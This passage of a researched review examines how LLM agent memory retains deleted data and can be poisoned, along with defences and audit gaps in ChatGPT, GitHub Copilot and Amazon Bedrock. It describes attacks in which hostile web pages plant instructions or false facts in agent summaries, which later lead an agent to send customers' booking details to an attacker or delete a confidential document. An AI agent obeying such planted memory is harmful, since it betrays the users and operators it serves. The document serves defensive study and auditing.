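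Yao and colleagues found that deleting the memory record while a session was still running made no difference to leakage. The information remained in summaries, in plans the agent had not yet carried out, and in the key-value cache, which stores a model's intermediate calculations so it doesn't have to process the same text again. They removed it by restoring the session to a point before the information arrived and replaying the rest without it. This can't undo a message the agent has already sent.

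Chen and colleagues did not measure residue in caches or embeddings separately. Their raw-only mode left the old embedding in place, but raw-message memory still scored zero because the attacker could only question the agent. An attacker with the index files might recover more. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a common database for embeddings. The database stopped returning the records, but all 500 vectors were still on disk. In a separate test on 98 biographies of living people, they recovered about a quarter of the names from deleted vectors.

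Memory software can create another copy of a memory while deleting it. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) examined the code of mem0 and found that its delete operation wrote the deleted memory's text into a history table.

### Requests to forget everyday facts

*Deployment-Time Memorization* tested deletion procedures that were given the exact string to remove. Users are more likely to ask the agent in ordinary words to forget something. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested 135 such requests, including ones to forget a home address, everything medical, or a particular period. They compared each conversation with a copy that lacked the request, so a system got no credit for forgetting a fact it had never stored.

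No system fully met more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). This standard is strict, because one wrong answer about an unrelated fact counts as a failure. On the simpler question of whether the agent stopped giving the information when asked, the six memory systems succeeded 7% to 41% of the time.

Often, the request to forget didn't cause a deletion. The simplest system had no way to delete, so it stored the request as one more memory. Other systems deleted too much. With GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem scored 38% for forgetting, the best of the six with that model, but retained only 20% of the unrelated facts that the test checked. On the stronger models, requests to replace an old fact with a new one seemed to work, but trick questions brought the old value back.

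Deleting a statement and everything derived from it may still leave the fact recoverable. Suppose Nadia asks her agent to forget that she is changing jobs. Her calendar still lists two interviews, and one of her emails is about when her notice period ends. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2026) tested deletion on 456 secrets that were also implied by other messages. After the message stating each secret and everything derived from it were deleted, a model given the remaining evidence could still identify the secret in 85 to 99% of cases. The agents themselves did so less often because their searches missed some of the evidence. Questioning an agent would therefore have made the deletion look more successful than it was. These figures don't show how common such secrets are, since the team designed every one to be inferable.

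### How much a thorough deletion removes

An operator who doesn't know which summaries contain a deleted fact can remove every summary the model wrote with that fact in its context. Ameur and colleagues built Linera, which does this with encryption. It computes the key for each memory from the keys of everything in the model's context when the model wrote that memory. Destroying the key for one message makes every memory derived from it unreadable, including copies in old backups, without anyone having to find them.

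In one test, an attacker had every stored file and all the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets that were meant to be forgotten. Giving each entry its own key and destroying only the deleted message's key still left 67 recoverable, because the derived memories had their own keys. With Linera, the attacker recovered none.

The disadvantage is that Linera also destroys memories that have nothing to do with the deleted fact. If a model saw *f* messages when it wrote a memory, and users delete a random share *p* of all messages, the chance that the memory survives is about

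(1 − *p*)*ᶠ*

A session summary may draw on 130 messages. If users delete 1% of messages, such a summary has a 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.27 chance of surviving, while a fact extracted from a window of four messages has a 0.99⁴ = 0.96 chance. Measured losses were close to what these figures predict, at 73.0% of session summaries and 3.8% of memories from four-message windows. The smaller windows also gave better answers in tests, so long session summaries seem a poor choice for a system likely to receive deletion requests. The operator can rebuild lost memories from the surviving messages, but this takes another model call for each affected session or window.

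### What ChatGPT's controls delete

The table shows what OpenAI's help pages say each of ChatGPT's memory controls does.

| User's action | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a chat | The chat, from view at once and normally from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Saved memories made from it, and files saved separately |
| Delete a saved memory | The memory, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | Mentions of the same information in past chats |
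| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Information remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Turn off "Reference saved memories" | Nothing already saved, but chat history goes off too | The saved memories |

For saved memories, deleting a chat therefore resembles Chen and colleagues' raw-only mode. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* tells users who want to remove something fully to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared it. OpenAI's main memory page says they should also check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. A user would have to remember every conversation in which the subject came up.

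The order of these steps may matter. OpenAI warns that if a user turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. Someone who clears the memory but keeps the old chats could therefore find the same information in memory again.

OpenAI is less clear about its newer background memory. It advises users to delete both the items in the memory summary and the chats they came from, and notes that updates can take time to spread. It does not say whether deleting one chat also removes what the background memory learned from it. A user could test this by mentioning an unusual fact in a single chat, waiting for it to appear in the summary, deleting the chat and checking the summary again after 30 days. If the fact had disappeared, that would be only partial evidence of deletion, because the summary omits some of what ChatGPT remembers.

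The 30-day limit for chats has exceptions. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that the company may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, and that the limit doesn't apply to chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent it relied on or when it no longer needs the data. Exceptions include legal obligations and legal claims. The regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so an inferred preference can qualify even though the person never stated it.

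Under European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions and profiling, the right to erasure covers both the data used to build a profile and the profile itself. If Nadia validly asked a company to erase her data about the Leeds trip, deleting the conversation but keeping "Prefers hotels under £120 a night" would probably not be enough. The right to data portability covers only data that a person provided, and the authorities exclude inferred data from it, so a memory profile could be missing from a portable export and still be subject to erasure.

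The guidelines predate LLM agents and leave several questions open, including what counts as an erasure request. A person who deletes a chat may want the company to erase everything it learned from the chat, or may only want a shorter list of conversations. Article 17 doesn't require particular wording, but it also doesn't state that pressing a delete button on one record counts as a request to erase all the records derived from it.

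A summary may also combine information about several people. Nadia's includes Tom's supposed complaint about the Wharf Hotel. If Tom asked the company to erase it, the company would have to find it in the memory stored for Nadia and remove it without damaging what she wanted to keep. Linera's losses show how much the other person could lose through a cautious deletion.

Inferences that the system could make again are even harder to delete. Erasing the note that Nadia is changing jobs does little if the agent can work it out from her calendar the next day, but erasing every record that supports the inference would remove appointments she needs. Xie and colleagues cite legal scholarship from 2019 that already treated deleting inferences as a difficult problem for data protection law. An organisation could instead keep the records and block the inference, but it would then have to store a description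 of what the agent must not conclude.

How thoroughly data must be erased from storage is also unsettled. Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that hiding a vector from searches while leaving it on disk may breach the GDPR, though this is their interpretation, not a regulator's decision. A company that checks only whether its database still returns the record would not detect the remaining vector.

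## GitHub Copilot Memory and other designs that keep sources attached

To delete everything an agent derived from a conversation, an operator needs a record of where each memory came from. GitHub Copilot Memory keeps such a record for what it learns about code, and its agents use the record to check a memory before relying on it. This works best for claims that can be checked against the code. For claims that are harder to check, other designs limit either what gets into memory or what an agent may do because of it.

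### What Copilot remembers and who reads it

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which store each project's files and their history. Developers usually propose changes through pull requests, which others review before merging. Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, includes agents that write code, review pull requests and work from the command line. These agents all share one memory.

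GitHub's documentation divides this memory into facts about a repository, such as coding conventions and build commands, and preferences that a user stated or implied. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026), an engineering post, gives an example of a fact. While reviewing a pull request, an agent notices that a version number appears in three files and must be changed in all of them together. It stores that rule, the reason for remembering it, and the file and line number of each place that supports it. This is an inferred write, but the agent makes it through a tool call, which is an event that can be logged.

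Copilot Memory was opt-in at first. In March, GitHub announced that it was on by default for individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). Companies still have to allow it before their staff can use it.

Copilot stores a fact about a repository only during a task started by someone who has write access and has memory turned on. Other users' agents can then read the fact when they work on the same repository. In January, GitHub described these users as having read permission, which everyone has on a public repository. Preferences are more private because they apply to one user across repositories and are not shared with other people's agents.

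The write-access rule stops a stranger from starting a task that writes to memory, but it doesn't control whose text the agent reads during the task. If a maintainer asks Copilot to review a stranger's pull request, the stranger's claims could be stored under the maintainer's permission. This could happen even if the pull request is rejected, because GitHub confirms that facts can come from pull requests that closed without merging.

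Copilot deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, but the timer may restart each time an agent validates and uses the entry, so a false entry that keeps passing validation could stay indefinitely. Repository owners can review and delete facts, and GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026) describes how administrators can export preferences for auditing. Turning memory off for a repository stops agents from reading its facts but doesn't delete them, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

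### What a citation check can catch

In the design GitHub described in January, the service puts a repository's most recent memories into the prompt when a session starts, with instructions for the agent to open the cited lines before it applies a memory. If the code contradicts the memory, or the cited lines don't exist, the agent should store a corrected version. If the memory is accurate and useful, the agent should store it again, which renews its date. GitHub considered cleaning up the store in a background process instead, but judged that this would be complex and expensive.

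To test the check, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the entries, but it doesn't give the number of cases. These falsehoods were the easiest for the check to catch. A harder test would use a false claim with a real and relevant citation.

Suppose an entry states that the company's security team has approved a software package, and cites the line that loads the package. The line exists and the project uses the package, so the agent might reasonably accept the entry, even though nothing in the repository shows whether anyone approved the package. Entries about policies generally have this problem, because code can show what a team does without showing what it has permitted.

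GitHub's documentation makes a similar distinction for preferences, which the agent confirms using its "best judgment". A preference's citations may include the user's own words, which would help a human reviewer even where the agent has nothing to check. In Nadia's case, a quotation would preserve the words "this time".

Citations work well for code because an agent can check a claim about what a file contains by reading the file. Reopening a travel page to check an anonymous comment about Canal House's refunds would show only that the comment was still there, not whether it was true.

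The check also depends on a model carrying it out. GitHub now states that Copilot uses only validated facts, but it doesn't describe any fixed code that would enforce this. In the January design, the memory was already in the context window when the agent began checking it, so an entry containing an instruction might influence the check. GitHub's test used false facts and didn't cover entries containing instructions.

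Developers seem to benefit from the memory. In a live comparison, they merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. An operator who turned memory off to be safe would give up that gain.

### Rebuilding memory from source records

Copilot can correct a memory because it can still consult the code. Other agents can correct theirs too if their developers design derived memory to be rebuilt from its sources. The system stores each raw record unchanged with an identifier, and each summary or preference lists the identifiers of the records behind it. If a record turns out to be hostile, the operator removes it, deletes every entry that lists it, and has the model rewrite those entries from the remaining records.

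Lin and colleagues find that defences for stored memory are less developed than those for retrieval. They list what such defences would need, including write logs, dated snapshots of the store and audits of what compression removed. The best evidence that rebuilding works comes from research on deletion. Chen and colleagues recovered no markers from summaries that a model had rewritten from cleaned text. Rebuilding is harder after poisoning because the operator must first identify the hostile record. Otherwise, the model will read it again and may write the same false memory.

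Keeping every raw record also means keeping more private material. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) eases this conflict between auditing and privacy a little by using a log that doesn't hold the text of memories. For each memory, the log holds a hash, a short code computed from the entry's identifier and digital signature. When someone deletes a memory, the system adds a marker with its identifier and the reason. An auditor can then confirm that the entry existed and that someone removed it.

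### Labels that survive summarisation

A list of sources helps an investigator after an attack, but preventing one requires the system to use the source while the agent is acting. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a defence that does this in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. Ordinary software labels each entry by how the material arrived, and the model that writes the summary can't change the label. From least to most authority, the labels are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system.

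A summary often draws on several sources, so it has no single origin. Xu and colleagues therefore assign authority to each claim within it. If sources *o*₁ to *oₙ* support a claim *q*, then

authority(*q*) ≤ min(authority(*o*₁), …, authority(*oₙ*))

A claim based on both Nadia's message and a web page would count as external. Only a recorded event, such as Nadia confirming that particular action, can raise the claim's trust level.

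Before the agent uses a tool, a gate finds the memories that supplied the details of the call, such as the recipient of a payment, and compares their authority with the risk of the action. External memories are enough for reading, but sending a message, buying something or changing a password requires a memory the user has confirmed. The table shows results for 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions, with memories written by the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B.

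| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 100% |
| Content filter | 20.0% | 50% |
| Gate without source labels | 0% | 0% |
| Gate with source labels | 0% | 100% |

Without a gate, labels were no better than having no defence. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time when the summariser was made to mention sources in the text of each memory, compared with 86.7% for ordinary summaries. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models often ignore tags.

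The test's design guaranteed the perfect score in the last row as long as the labels were correct, because the gate required a recorded confirmation, which every legitimate action had and no attack did. The results with damaged labels are more informative. When 20% of the source labels were missing, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

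The gate also controls the agent's actions but not its beliefs. The agent could still tell Nadia that Canal House refunds late cancellations, because answering a question is low-risk. If she then asked it to book the hotel, her own request would authorise the booking.

### How far a label should spread

Some systems have each writer sign its entries cryptographically, so that nobody else can forge them. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) argues that a signature proves who wrote an entry but not that the entry is true. A hijacked plugin with permission to write to memory would produce valid signatures on false entries. Ouyang and Hou show that false entries also get valid signatures without a hijacking, because an agent that summarises a hostile page signs the summary itself.

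*MemLineage* therefore adds a graph that links each new memory to the earlier ones in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight *w* from 0 to 1 for how much the earlier memory influenced the new one. Trust is a number from 0 to 3, where higher means less trustworthy, and a new memory *c* takes the worst value among its strongly linked parents *p*:

trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }

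The threshold *τ* is hard to set. Ouyang and Hou model a chain of summaries in which the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before. The fourth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7³ = 0.31 and the fifth 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label would survive four rounds of summarising and be lost in the fifth. They recommend a threshold of 0.1 or lower for chains of that length.

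A low threshold marks more harmless memories as untrusted. In the simplest version, every memory in the context counts as a full parent. If 1% of messages contained outside material, a summary of 130 messages would have a 73% chance of being marked untrusted, by the same calculation used for Linera's losses. A second model can estimate the weights more precisely, but a hostile text might cause it to report that the text had no influence. By default, *MemLineage* treats a new memory as trusted if no link exceeds the threshold.

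In a scripted simulation with no live model, signatures alone stopped one of three types of attack, and *MemLineage* stopped all three. A small test with a live model used six banking tasks in a deliberately vulnerable set-up. Attacks succeeded six times with signatures alone and never with *MemLineage*. If an untrusted note supplied the payee for a transfer but a trusted bill gives the right one, the gate can substitute the payee from the bill and let the agent continue, instead of refusing the transfer.

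### Narrower saving rules

A system can avoid some of this tracking by saving less. Torres and colleagues compared three increasingly strict saving rules in their defence against GhostWriter, an attack that had put false messages into memory in about 98% of trials.

Under the loosest rule, a model decides whether a memory would be useful later. This rule admitted about 97% of the poisoned entries with GPT-5.4 mini and 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Usefulness is a poor test of safety because a false change to a colleague's email address looks just as useful as a real one.

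The intermediate rule scores each memory from 0 to 1 on several properties, including its type and how well the system can identify its origin. It computes

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

and rejects any memory that scores 0.6 or more. An instruction has a type score of 1 and an untrusted email an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction from such an email scores 0.8 and fails. Contact details have a type score of only 0.1, so a false address from the same email scores 0.08 and passes. Facts have a type score of 0, which means this part of the rule can never reject one, whatever its source. The rule still admitted between 70 and 84% of poisoned entries with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

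The strictest rule uses a seven-point checklist, including whether a memory could change the agent's behaviour, contradicts other memories or makes an unverifiable claim. A second model then checks for signs that the text manipulated the first. The write rate fell to an average of 15% with three of the models but stayed at 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest.

In the tests, strict rules made the agent only slightly less useful. On A-MEM, the score for matching reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 with most models. However, the questions covered only five simulated working days, and a rule that discards an apparently pointless detail may do more harm over a year. Tests of such rules also need to distinguish safety from forgetfulness. *MemPoison*, the July study by Gao and colleagues, includes a control that rejects every memory, which shows how much usefulness an agent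 loses when it stores none.

### Holding entries for approval

*MemSentry* (2026) quarantines every write from an unverified outside source, regardless of its content, so ordinary-sounding text does not help a weak-signal attack avoid quarantine. But an assistant that mostly reads web pages and email would have to quarantine most of what it learned.

Someone or something must then decide which entries to release from quarantine. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) leaves this to the software that runs the agent, which can promote an entry only into a structured form with little authority. The paper acknowledges that this makes memory less expressive. In Lin and colleagues' VerificAgent, people audit candidate memories before the system freezes the set. That could suit a company that maintains one set of procedures for many agents, but it is a lot of work for one person's assistant.

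The usual objection, and a reasonable one, is that people who see many approval prompts stop reading them. Xu and colleagues did not measure this, and their perfect score for legitimate actions assumes that the user had already confirmed each one. Even an attentive user may lack the information to judge a request, as with the claim about Canal House's refunds.

A system that asks for permission only when an untrusted memory is about to support a risky action should interrupt the user less often, because most memories never lead to a payment or a message. The user would also know what the risk was. A system that asks when it saves a memory can still explain the consequences. For example, Copilot's permission prompt now shows whether an entry will be private or visible to everyone who contributes to the repository.

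### Monitoring memories after they are written

Other defences try to catch hostile entries after they have been stored. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) gives each entry a trust score that declines with time, filters out low-scoring entries at retrieval and deletes those that are also old. Age is a crude guide to trust, because a record of a food allergy doesn't become less true after a year, and a planted entry has its highest score when it is new.

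A-MemGuard instead retrieves related memories, compares the reasoning each would lead to, and treats disagreement as a warning. Torres and colleagues argue that this can't work for stored facts, which have no chain of reasoning to compare. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* points out that an attacker could also plant enough similar entries to make a false memory look normal.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMem, a system that monitors the agent's actions instead of its stored entries. ShadowMem keeps separate notes on what the user wants and on anything suspicious that has happened. Before each action, a small model updates the notes and uses them to approve or block the action. The agent never sees the notes, although what it reads and does can still influence them.

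In one test, a hostile user led the agent through a series of harmless-looking steps towards a harmful result. ShadowMem cut the success rate of these attacks from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 17 of 18 legitimate tasks. In another test, hostile text appeared repeatedly in the material the agent read. With GPT-4o-mini, ShadowMem cut the attack success rate from 98.2% to zero, while the share of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 62.2% to 59.5%. Without training, the small model blocked all of the hostile user's attacks but also every legitimate task.

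Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked, which few of the other studies did. Attacks by the hostile user then succeeded 12.5% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when the attackers could also read ShadowMem's notes and had a coding agent rewrite their requests. In one successful attack, the user wanted the agent to delete a confidential document and said beforehand that it was an outdated copy. ShadowMem accepted this because nothing in the session contradicted it.

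Wang and colleagues place memory poisoning outside the scope of their study, and these results don't show that ShadowMem would stop it. ShadowMem's notes start empty with each task, so they would contain no trace of a web page that planted a memory months earlier. The poisoned memory would arrive as background information, much like the explanation about the outdated copy.

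## What audits and reviews would find in each case

Source labels and approval queues help an investigator only if someone set them up before the attack. Otherwise, the investigator has to work from whatever records the system kept. On Amazon Bedrock, those records may be enough to trace a poisoned memory to the page it came from, but developers have to turn most of them on, and some can expire long before the memory does.

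### An investigation on Bedrock

Suppose a company's network monitoring shows that its travel assistant sent a customer's booking details to an unfamiliar domain. The company built the assistant on Bedrock Agents and set it to retain memory for 365 days. The cause is the attack that Unit 42 demonstrated. The assistant read a hostile web page, its summary of that session included the attacker's instructions, and it followed them during a booking seven weeks later. At first, the investigator knows only the domain and the time of the request.

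To explain the request, the investigator needs the page's text as the assistant received it, the model call that summarised the session, the stored summary, and the later prompt that included it. For this kind of work, Unit 42 recommends Bedrock's Model Invocation Logs, which record prompts and responses, and Trace, which records the agent's steps.

AWS's *Track agent's step-by-step reasoning process using trace* explains that a trace includes the prompt for each step, what the agent passed to a tool and what the tool returned. The first session's trace would show the hostile page with its hidden text. The booking session's trace would show the poisoned memory inside the prompt, followed by the request to the unknown domain. To get a trace, the application has to set the enableTrace parameter each time it calls the agent. The trace arrives with the agent's response, so the application also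 has to save it.

Trace probably doesn't cover the summarising call. AWS's list of the steps a trace can contain includes pre-processing and orchestration, but not memory summarisation. This makes sense because summarising begins after the session has ended, when there is no response for a trace to accompany. Unit 42 says that Trace gives visibility into "memory interactions", which is true when an agent uses its memory but doesn't seem to be true when the service writes it.

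The invocation log is the best candidate for that step. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, this log is off by default. Once a developer turns it on, it collects the full request and response for supported calls in one account and region. AWS doesn't explicitly say whether the supported calls include the summarising calls that Bedrock Agents makes in the background. A developer could find out by using an unusual phrase in a test session, ending the session, and searching the log for a summarising prompt that contains the phrase.

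A log entry holds up to 100 KB of input and 100 KB of output. Anything larger goes to Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, if the developer has provided a location there. A prompt containing the full text of a long web page could exceed the limit, so a company that logged only to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, might lack the prompts with the most outside text.

The log entries also have no field for a session or a memory. They record the model, the time and the account role that made the call, plus any tags the caller adds. In this investigation, investigators can search for the domain name instead. The attacker's instructions would normally have to include it, so the search should find the page, the summary and every later prompt that contained the summary. A false claim about a hotel's refund policy would be harder to trace because it has no such distinctive text and the summariser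 may have reworded it.

The stored summary is available even if the company turned on no logging. AWS's *MemorySessionSummary* lists its fields: identifiers for the memory and the session, the session's start time, an expiry time, and the text. None of these identifies the web page, but an investigator can use the session identifier to find the session's saved trace, if there is one, which contains the page. The investigator should copy the summary before anyone clears the memory, since it may be the only record of what the model wrote.

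AWS's *Enable memory summarization log delivery* describes a log that a developer enables separately for each agent alias, which is a named deployment of an agent. AWS says this log records failures caused by a customised prompt or parser. In Unit 42's attack, the default prompt ran without failing, so the log might contain nothing about the attack.

The other record is CloudTrail, AWS's general audit service, which logs who made a call, when and from which network address. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, the service records direct model calls by default, but developers must turn on logging for agent calls and pay extra for it. AWS's sample entry for a model call includes the model's name but not the prompt or response. CloudTrail could therefore show that someone used the agent at a certain time, but not what the agent read.

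| Step in the attack | Record that would show it | What the company must have set up |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the page | Trace of the first session, or the invocation log | Trace for that request and a place to save it, or invocation logging |
| The model writes the summary | The invocation log, if it covers the service's own calls | Invocation logging, with S3 for long prompts |
| The summary sits in memory | The stored summary | Nothing beyond memory itself |
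| The summary enters a later prompt | Trace of the later session, or the invocation log | The same as for the first step |
| The assistant sends the data | Trace of the later session, or the company's network logs | Trace and a place to save it, or network monitoring |

### Logs that expire before the memory

CloudTrail's free event history goes back 90 days, about a quarter of the longest time Bedrock Agents can keep a memory. CloudWatch keeps logs indefinitely by default. But AWS's *How do I restore or prevent deletion of logs or log groups* warns that if a developer sets a shorter period, CloudWatch deletes everything older and nobody can recover it. A company might well choose a shorter period to save money or to avoid keeping its customers' conversations.

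Let *M* be the number of days an entry stays in memory, and *D* the number of days between its last effect and the start of an investigation. To show where the entry came from, the logs have to last for

*L* ≥ *M* + *D*

If *M* is 365 and the company notices the problem within 30 days, it needs 395 days of logs. If it keeps only 90 days and the customer's next booking comes on day 200, CloudWatch will have deleted the records of the page and the summarising call 110 days before the attack has any effect. The investigator can still see the poisoned memory in the booking prompt, but not the page it came from.

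The logs may have to last even longer, because a new summary could restate the hostile text just before the old one expires. After *k* such summaries, the requirement becomes *kM* + *D*, or 760 days for two. Keeping memories for less time is cheaper than keeping logs for longer. With AWS's default memory retention of 30 days, two summaries in a row would require only 90 days of logs.

Developers who move to AgentCore, the successor service, get more records about memory, but these include little of its content. According to AWS's *AgentCore generate memory observability data*, the service by default reports only totals, such as the number of memory records created and the number of errors. Developers have to enable more detailed logs and spans, which are timed records of individual operations. The extraction log then identifies the session and event that a memory came from, which the old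 service's documentation does not offer. The fields listed for consolidation, in which the service merges new memories with existing ones, include the session but not the event, so memories that may combine several sources are harder to trace precisely.

Retrieval has a similar gap. The span for a memory search identifies the store and the part of it that the agent searched, but AWS lists no field for the records returned. An auditor would know when the agent searched its memory, but would need the prompt to learn what it found.

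### Memories that never appear as saves

An auditor might begin by searching the logs for calls to a memory tool. This works for GitHub Copilot's facts and worked for ChatGPT's saved memories, because the model saved both through tool calls. On an account that uses ChatGPT's newer background memory, the same search could return nothing while the profile kept growing, and an auditor could easily conclude that nothing had been stored.

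A list of saves is complete only if it covers every process that can write to the store. The auditor therefore needs to find out from the provider which processes those are, including any that run after or between conversations. In Strands Agents, for example, a log of tool calls would look normal but omit every save made by automatic extraction.

### Filters that never see the summary

A company may truthfully tell an auditor that it screens for prompt injection. But in the Bedrock case, an attached guardrail would have checked only harmless messages, before the model wrote the summary. A useful audit question is therefore whether anything checks the text in the form in which the system stores it in memory.

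Checking the stored text would probably have caught Unit 42's summary, which contained instructions under an odd heading. But a subtler attack may produce a summary that contains no instructions. *Trust No History*, a talk by Kaharova and Komenda at a conference of the security organisation OWASP, compares two memory entries about an invented supplier. One is a rule to approve the supplier's bank transfers, which an audit that searches for commands would flag. The other describes the supplier as a trusted partner since 2018 whose transfers have authorisation on file. This entry reads like ordinary background, but it could lead an agent to make the same transfers.

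The example is made up, but it is consistent with Dash and colleagues' tests, in which detectors did poorly on weak-signal attacks. It also suggests a better check than searching for suspicious wording: someone in finance could look for the claimed authorisation. That takes longer than running a filter, so it makes sense mainly for entries that could affect payments, access or other serious matters.

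### Reviews of a summary page or a sample

A person who reviews ChatGPT's memory reads a summary that OpenAI says can omit details. An enterprise auditor with access to a whole store can see more, but may have too many entries to read and would normally take a sample. Sampling works well for estimating how many entries contain personal data or lack a source, but it is poor at finding one planted entry and much worse at finding several that do harm only in combination, like those Gao and colleagues studied.

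Suppose a store holds 500 entries and the auditor reads 50 of them at random. The chance of reading a particular entry is 10%. The chance of reading both entries of a harmful pair is

(50/500) × (49/499) ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. For a group of three it is about 0.1%. Even an auditor who read all three might not connect them, if one named a cheaper booking agency and another gave a web address fifty entries later.

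An auditor could read every entry on one sensitive subject, such as payments or contact details, to see related records together. This would also match how agents use memory, since a request about bookings tends to retrieve entries about bookings. But the auditor would have to guess which subjects matter, and an entry might belong to more than one.

### Tests that end too soon

Security tests often give an agent a hostile document and check its next reply. Such a test misses any delayed effect and can lead to the wrong conclusion, as it would have for A-MEM in MemoryDojo.

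Kaharova and Komenda illustrate a slower version of the problem with a fictional bank's assistant. The assistant passes all 200 safety checks when testers judge each turn separately, but the share of risky requests it refuses falls from 95% to 62% in six weeks. Because the example is fictional, it shows how such a change could escape notice, not that one has happened. The speakers recommend repeating the same test requests and comparing the agent's answers with an earlier baseline.

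Such a comparison should catch a broad change in behaviour. It would be much less likely to catch an entry that changes behaviour only for one customer number or rare phrase, like the triggers in the May *MemPoison* tests.

A more direct test is to follow a harmless marker through the system. A tester could put an invented detail, such as the colour of a fictional hotel's front door, on a web page and have the agent summarise the page. The tester would then close the session, wait for any background processing to finish, and check whether the detail had entered the store. A later session about hotels would show whether the agent retrieved the detail and presented it as its own knowledge. This would test the route into memory without asking the agent to do anything dangerous, although a real attacker's wording might get through where the marker does not.

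### Inventories that leave out the copies

Companies that handle personal data usually keep an inventory of what they hold and when they delete it. If the inventory lists only chat transcripts, a company can delete every transcript on time and pass its own check while the summaries remain, as they did after Chen and colleagues' raw-only deletion.

Lin and colleagues list the places where one memory may leave derivatives: dialogue logs, summarised entries, search indexes, lessons the agent drew from experience, shared stores and audit records. Audit records make memory easier to audit, but they can also add more copies of it. Bedrock's invocation log, for example, contains full prompts, which include the agent's memory. If a customer returns for 20 sessions of five model calls each, the log may end up with 100 copies of the same summary.

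AWS does not say that deleting a stored summary also removes it from the logs, and CloudWatch keeps its copies indefinitely by default. A complete inventory would therefore list every store derived from a transcript and the logs that recorded the process. Companies could then set a deletion date for each and explain to customers why a log has to be kept longer than the memory it describes.

### Whether logging every model call is enough

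A company could close some of these gaps by recording all of its models' inputs and outputs. A model writes most derived memory, and a model has to read an entry before that entry can affect a reply, so a complete log would contain both events. It would also contain text that users and reviewers never saw, such as the hidden part of Unit 42's page.

Some changes to memory don't involve a model call. The installer for the OpenClaw skill devinism edited the agent's files directly, and anyone with access to a developer's computer can do the same to Claude Code's notes. A log of model calls would show the altered text when the agent next loaded it, but not who had changed it. To trace these changes, a company would need a separate record of every change to the store, whether a model, a program or a person made it.

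Most obviously, a company needs to keep the log at least as long as the memory. Connecting log entries across sessions takes more work. If obeying a poisoned memory leads to a second memory that looks harmless, as can happen in MemoryDojo, the reviewer has to find the session that produced the second memory and the prompt the agent received in that session. Without identifiers, the reviewer would have to match entries by their wording, which becomes unreliable once a model has paraphrased them.

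Someone also has to review the log. Kaharova and Komenda's imaginary bank assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day with five model calls in each, which would produce about 91 million log entries a year. An investigator who already has a suspicious domain can search them quickly. Before the attack, nobody knows which domain to search for, so an automatic alert has to rely on something more general, such as an agent contacting an address for the first time. That alert might have caught the theft of the booking details, but it would not detect that an assistant had begun to favour one company's products.

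Many of the people affected also have no access to the log. ChatGPT's users can't inspect the calls that produce their profiles. The finance firm or food blogger whose rivals plant recommendations in other people's assistants can't inspect those assistants.

Even with a complete log, a reviewer who reruns a request without a suspected memory needs the same model for a fair comparison. If the provider has retired that model, a newer one might respond differently whether or not the memory is included.

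Full logging is nearly enough to reconstruct a suspected attack on a system like Bedrock Agents, which loads its whole memory into the prompt. It is much less useful for detecting one. It also gives the company another large collection of private conversations to protect, so the company should limit who can read the logs.

### What standards and the EU AI Act require

Of the documents discussed here, only OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications names memory poisoning as a separate risk, in its entry ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning. OWASP publishes lists of common security problems that many companies use as checklists. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* (2026) reports that the entry covers three routes into memory. Hostile material can enter a vector store through an untrusted source, spread between users through a shared session, or reach lasting memory when an agent summarises it.

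The last route is the one in Unit 42's demonstration, so the entry covers derived memory directly. Vectorize, which sells memory software, adds that finding such attacks requires comparing events across sessions, and that recovering from one may mean restoring an earlier copy of the store. It also points out that controls for ordinary prompt injection, which OWASP lists separately as LLM01, don't necessarily cover memory. An auditor could therefore refuse to accept evidence of those controls as evidence that memory is protected. But the OWASP list is guidance that no law obliges a company to follow.

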